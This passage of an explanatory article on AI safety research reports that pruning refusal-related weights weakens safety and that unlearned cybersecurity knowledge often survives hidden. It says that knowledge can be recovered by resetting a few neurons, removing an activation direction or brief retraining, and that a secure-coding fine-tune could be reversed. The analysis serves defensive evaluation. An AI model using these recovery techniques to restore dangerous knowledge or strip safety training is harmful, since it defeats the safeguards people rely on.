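In Wei and colleagues' work on refusals, the effect of removing weights depended on which ones they removed. Removing a random 10% lowered the model's average accuracy on ordinary tasks to below 50% and made it less safe. When they removed the weights that mattered least for refusals, accuracy held up and the model became slightly harder to manipulate. But in their set-difference experiment, they had also found weights that matter a great deal for refusals and much less for ordinary tasks.

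Pruning a model using only ordinary text is likely to remove some weights of that kind. For a GoodVibe model, adding secure programs to the sample text should reduce this risk.

### Knowledge that unlearning only hides

A study of unlearning shows in much more detail what a reversal involves. Unlearning means training a model to lose some knowledge, usually because that knowledge is dangerous. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives many of the figures.

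The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to pick A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

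The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, made cybersecurity text act as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal calculations. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output. They did this partly by raising the activity of neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times its original level, or hundreds of times for one method.

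In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from the model's activations, and the share of questions where the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

It makes sense that training would hide facts before removing them. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, making the model get a single fact wrong required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 凤凰网. Disrupting the answers to every cybersecurity question by changing a few dozen neurons is a much smaller change than removing each fact, and either one lowers the training loss.

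An earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) found the same weakness without examining the model's internals. They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten, then tested it on others that it couldn't have worked out from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The model must have kept those facts, since the retraining data didn't include them.

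Removal can last longer than this. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks feed-forward weights into interpretable features, deletes those related to a concept, and reports up to 38% better robustness than leading erasure methods. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme used *selective gradient masking*, which confines dangerous knowledge to chosen weights while the model is first learning it. After they removed those weights, restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after ordinary unlearning. Choosing where the model will store knowledge before it learns it seems to work better than searching for that knowledge afterwards.

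### Why a strengthened habit is different

GoodVibe has an easier task than unlearning. An unlearning method fails if someone can still extract the knowledge from the model, while GoodVibe only has to make the model use its security knowledge more often. The unlearning results are therefore no reason to think that GoodVibe's improvement is illusory.

A partial reversal also matters less for GoodVibe than for unlearning. If a model recovers one dangerous fact, someone can write it down, and repeating the unlearning won't undo the harm. If a coding model's share of secure programs falls from 87% to 80%, it's still much better than the original model, and its owner can repeat the short training. GoodVibe's ordinary users also have no reason to undo the change, whereas unlearning has to withstand people who want the knowledge back.

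But the habits that produce insecure code are still in GoodVibe's frozen weights, just as the cybersecurity facts were still in most of the unlearned models. Subtracting the update $\Delta W$ would restore the original model exactly. To bring back insecure coding, later training only has to weaken whatever now keeps those habits from showing, rather than teach them from scratch.

The unlearning study also suggests a better way to watch for reversal. The multiple-choice scores were misleading until Shone and Dunlap looked at the probabilities behind them. For code, researchers could measure how strongly the model prefers the secure program in pairs of secure and insecure ones, as Yan and Yao did when they studied attention heads. Suppose GoodVibe raises the log-probability of a length check from 2 below that of the unsafe alternative to 3 above it. Fine-tuning on a company's code might then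 reduce that lead to 0.5. The model would still usually write the check, and a count of secure programs might fall only modestly, but a little more training would reverse the preference.

Deeb and Roger's method would also work for code. Researchers could fine-tune a GoodVibe model on programs with SQL injection flaws and then test it for buffer overflows. If only SQL injection came back, GoodVibe probably trained the model to avoid each flaw separately. If buffer overflows came back too, the improvement probably depends on something more like a single mechanism for careful coding, which a small amount of bad code of any kind could disable.
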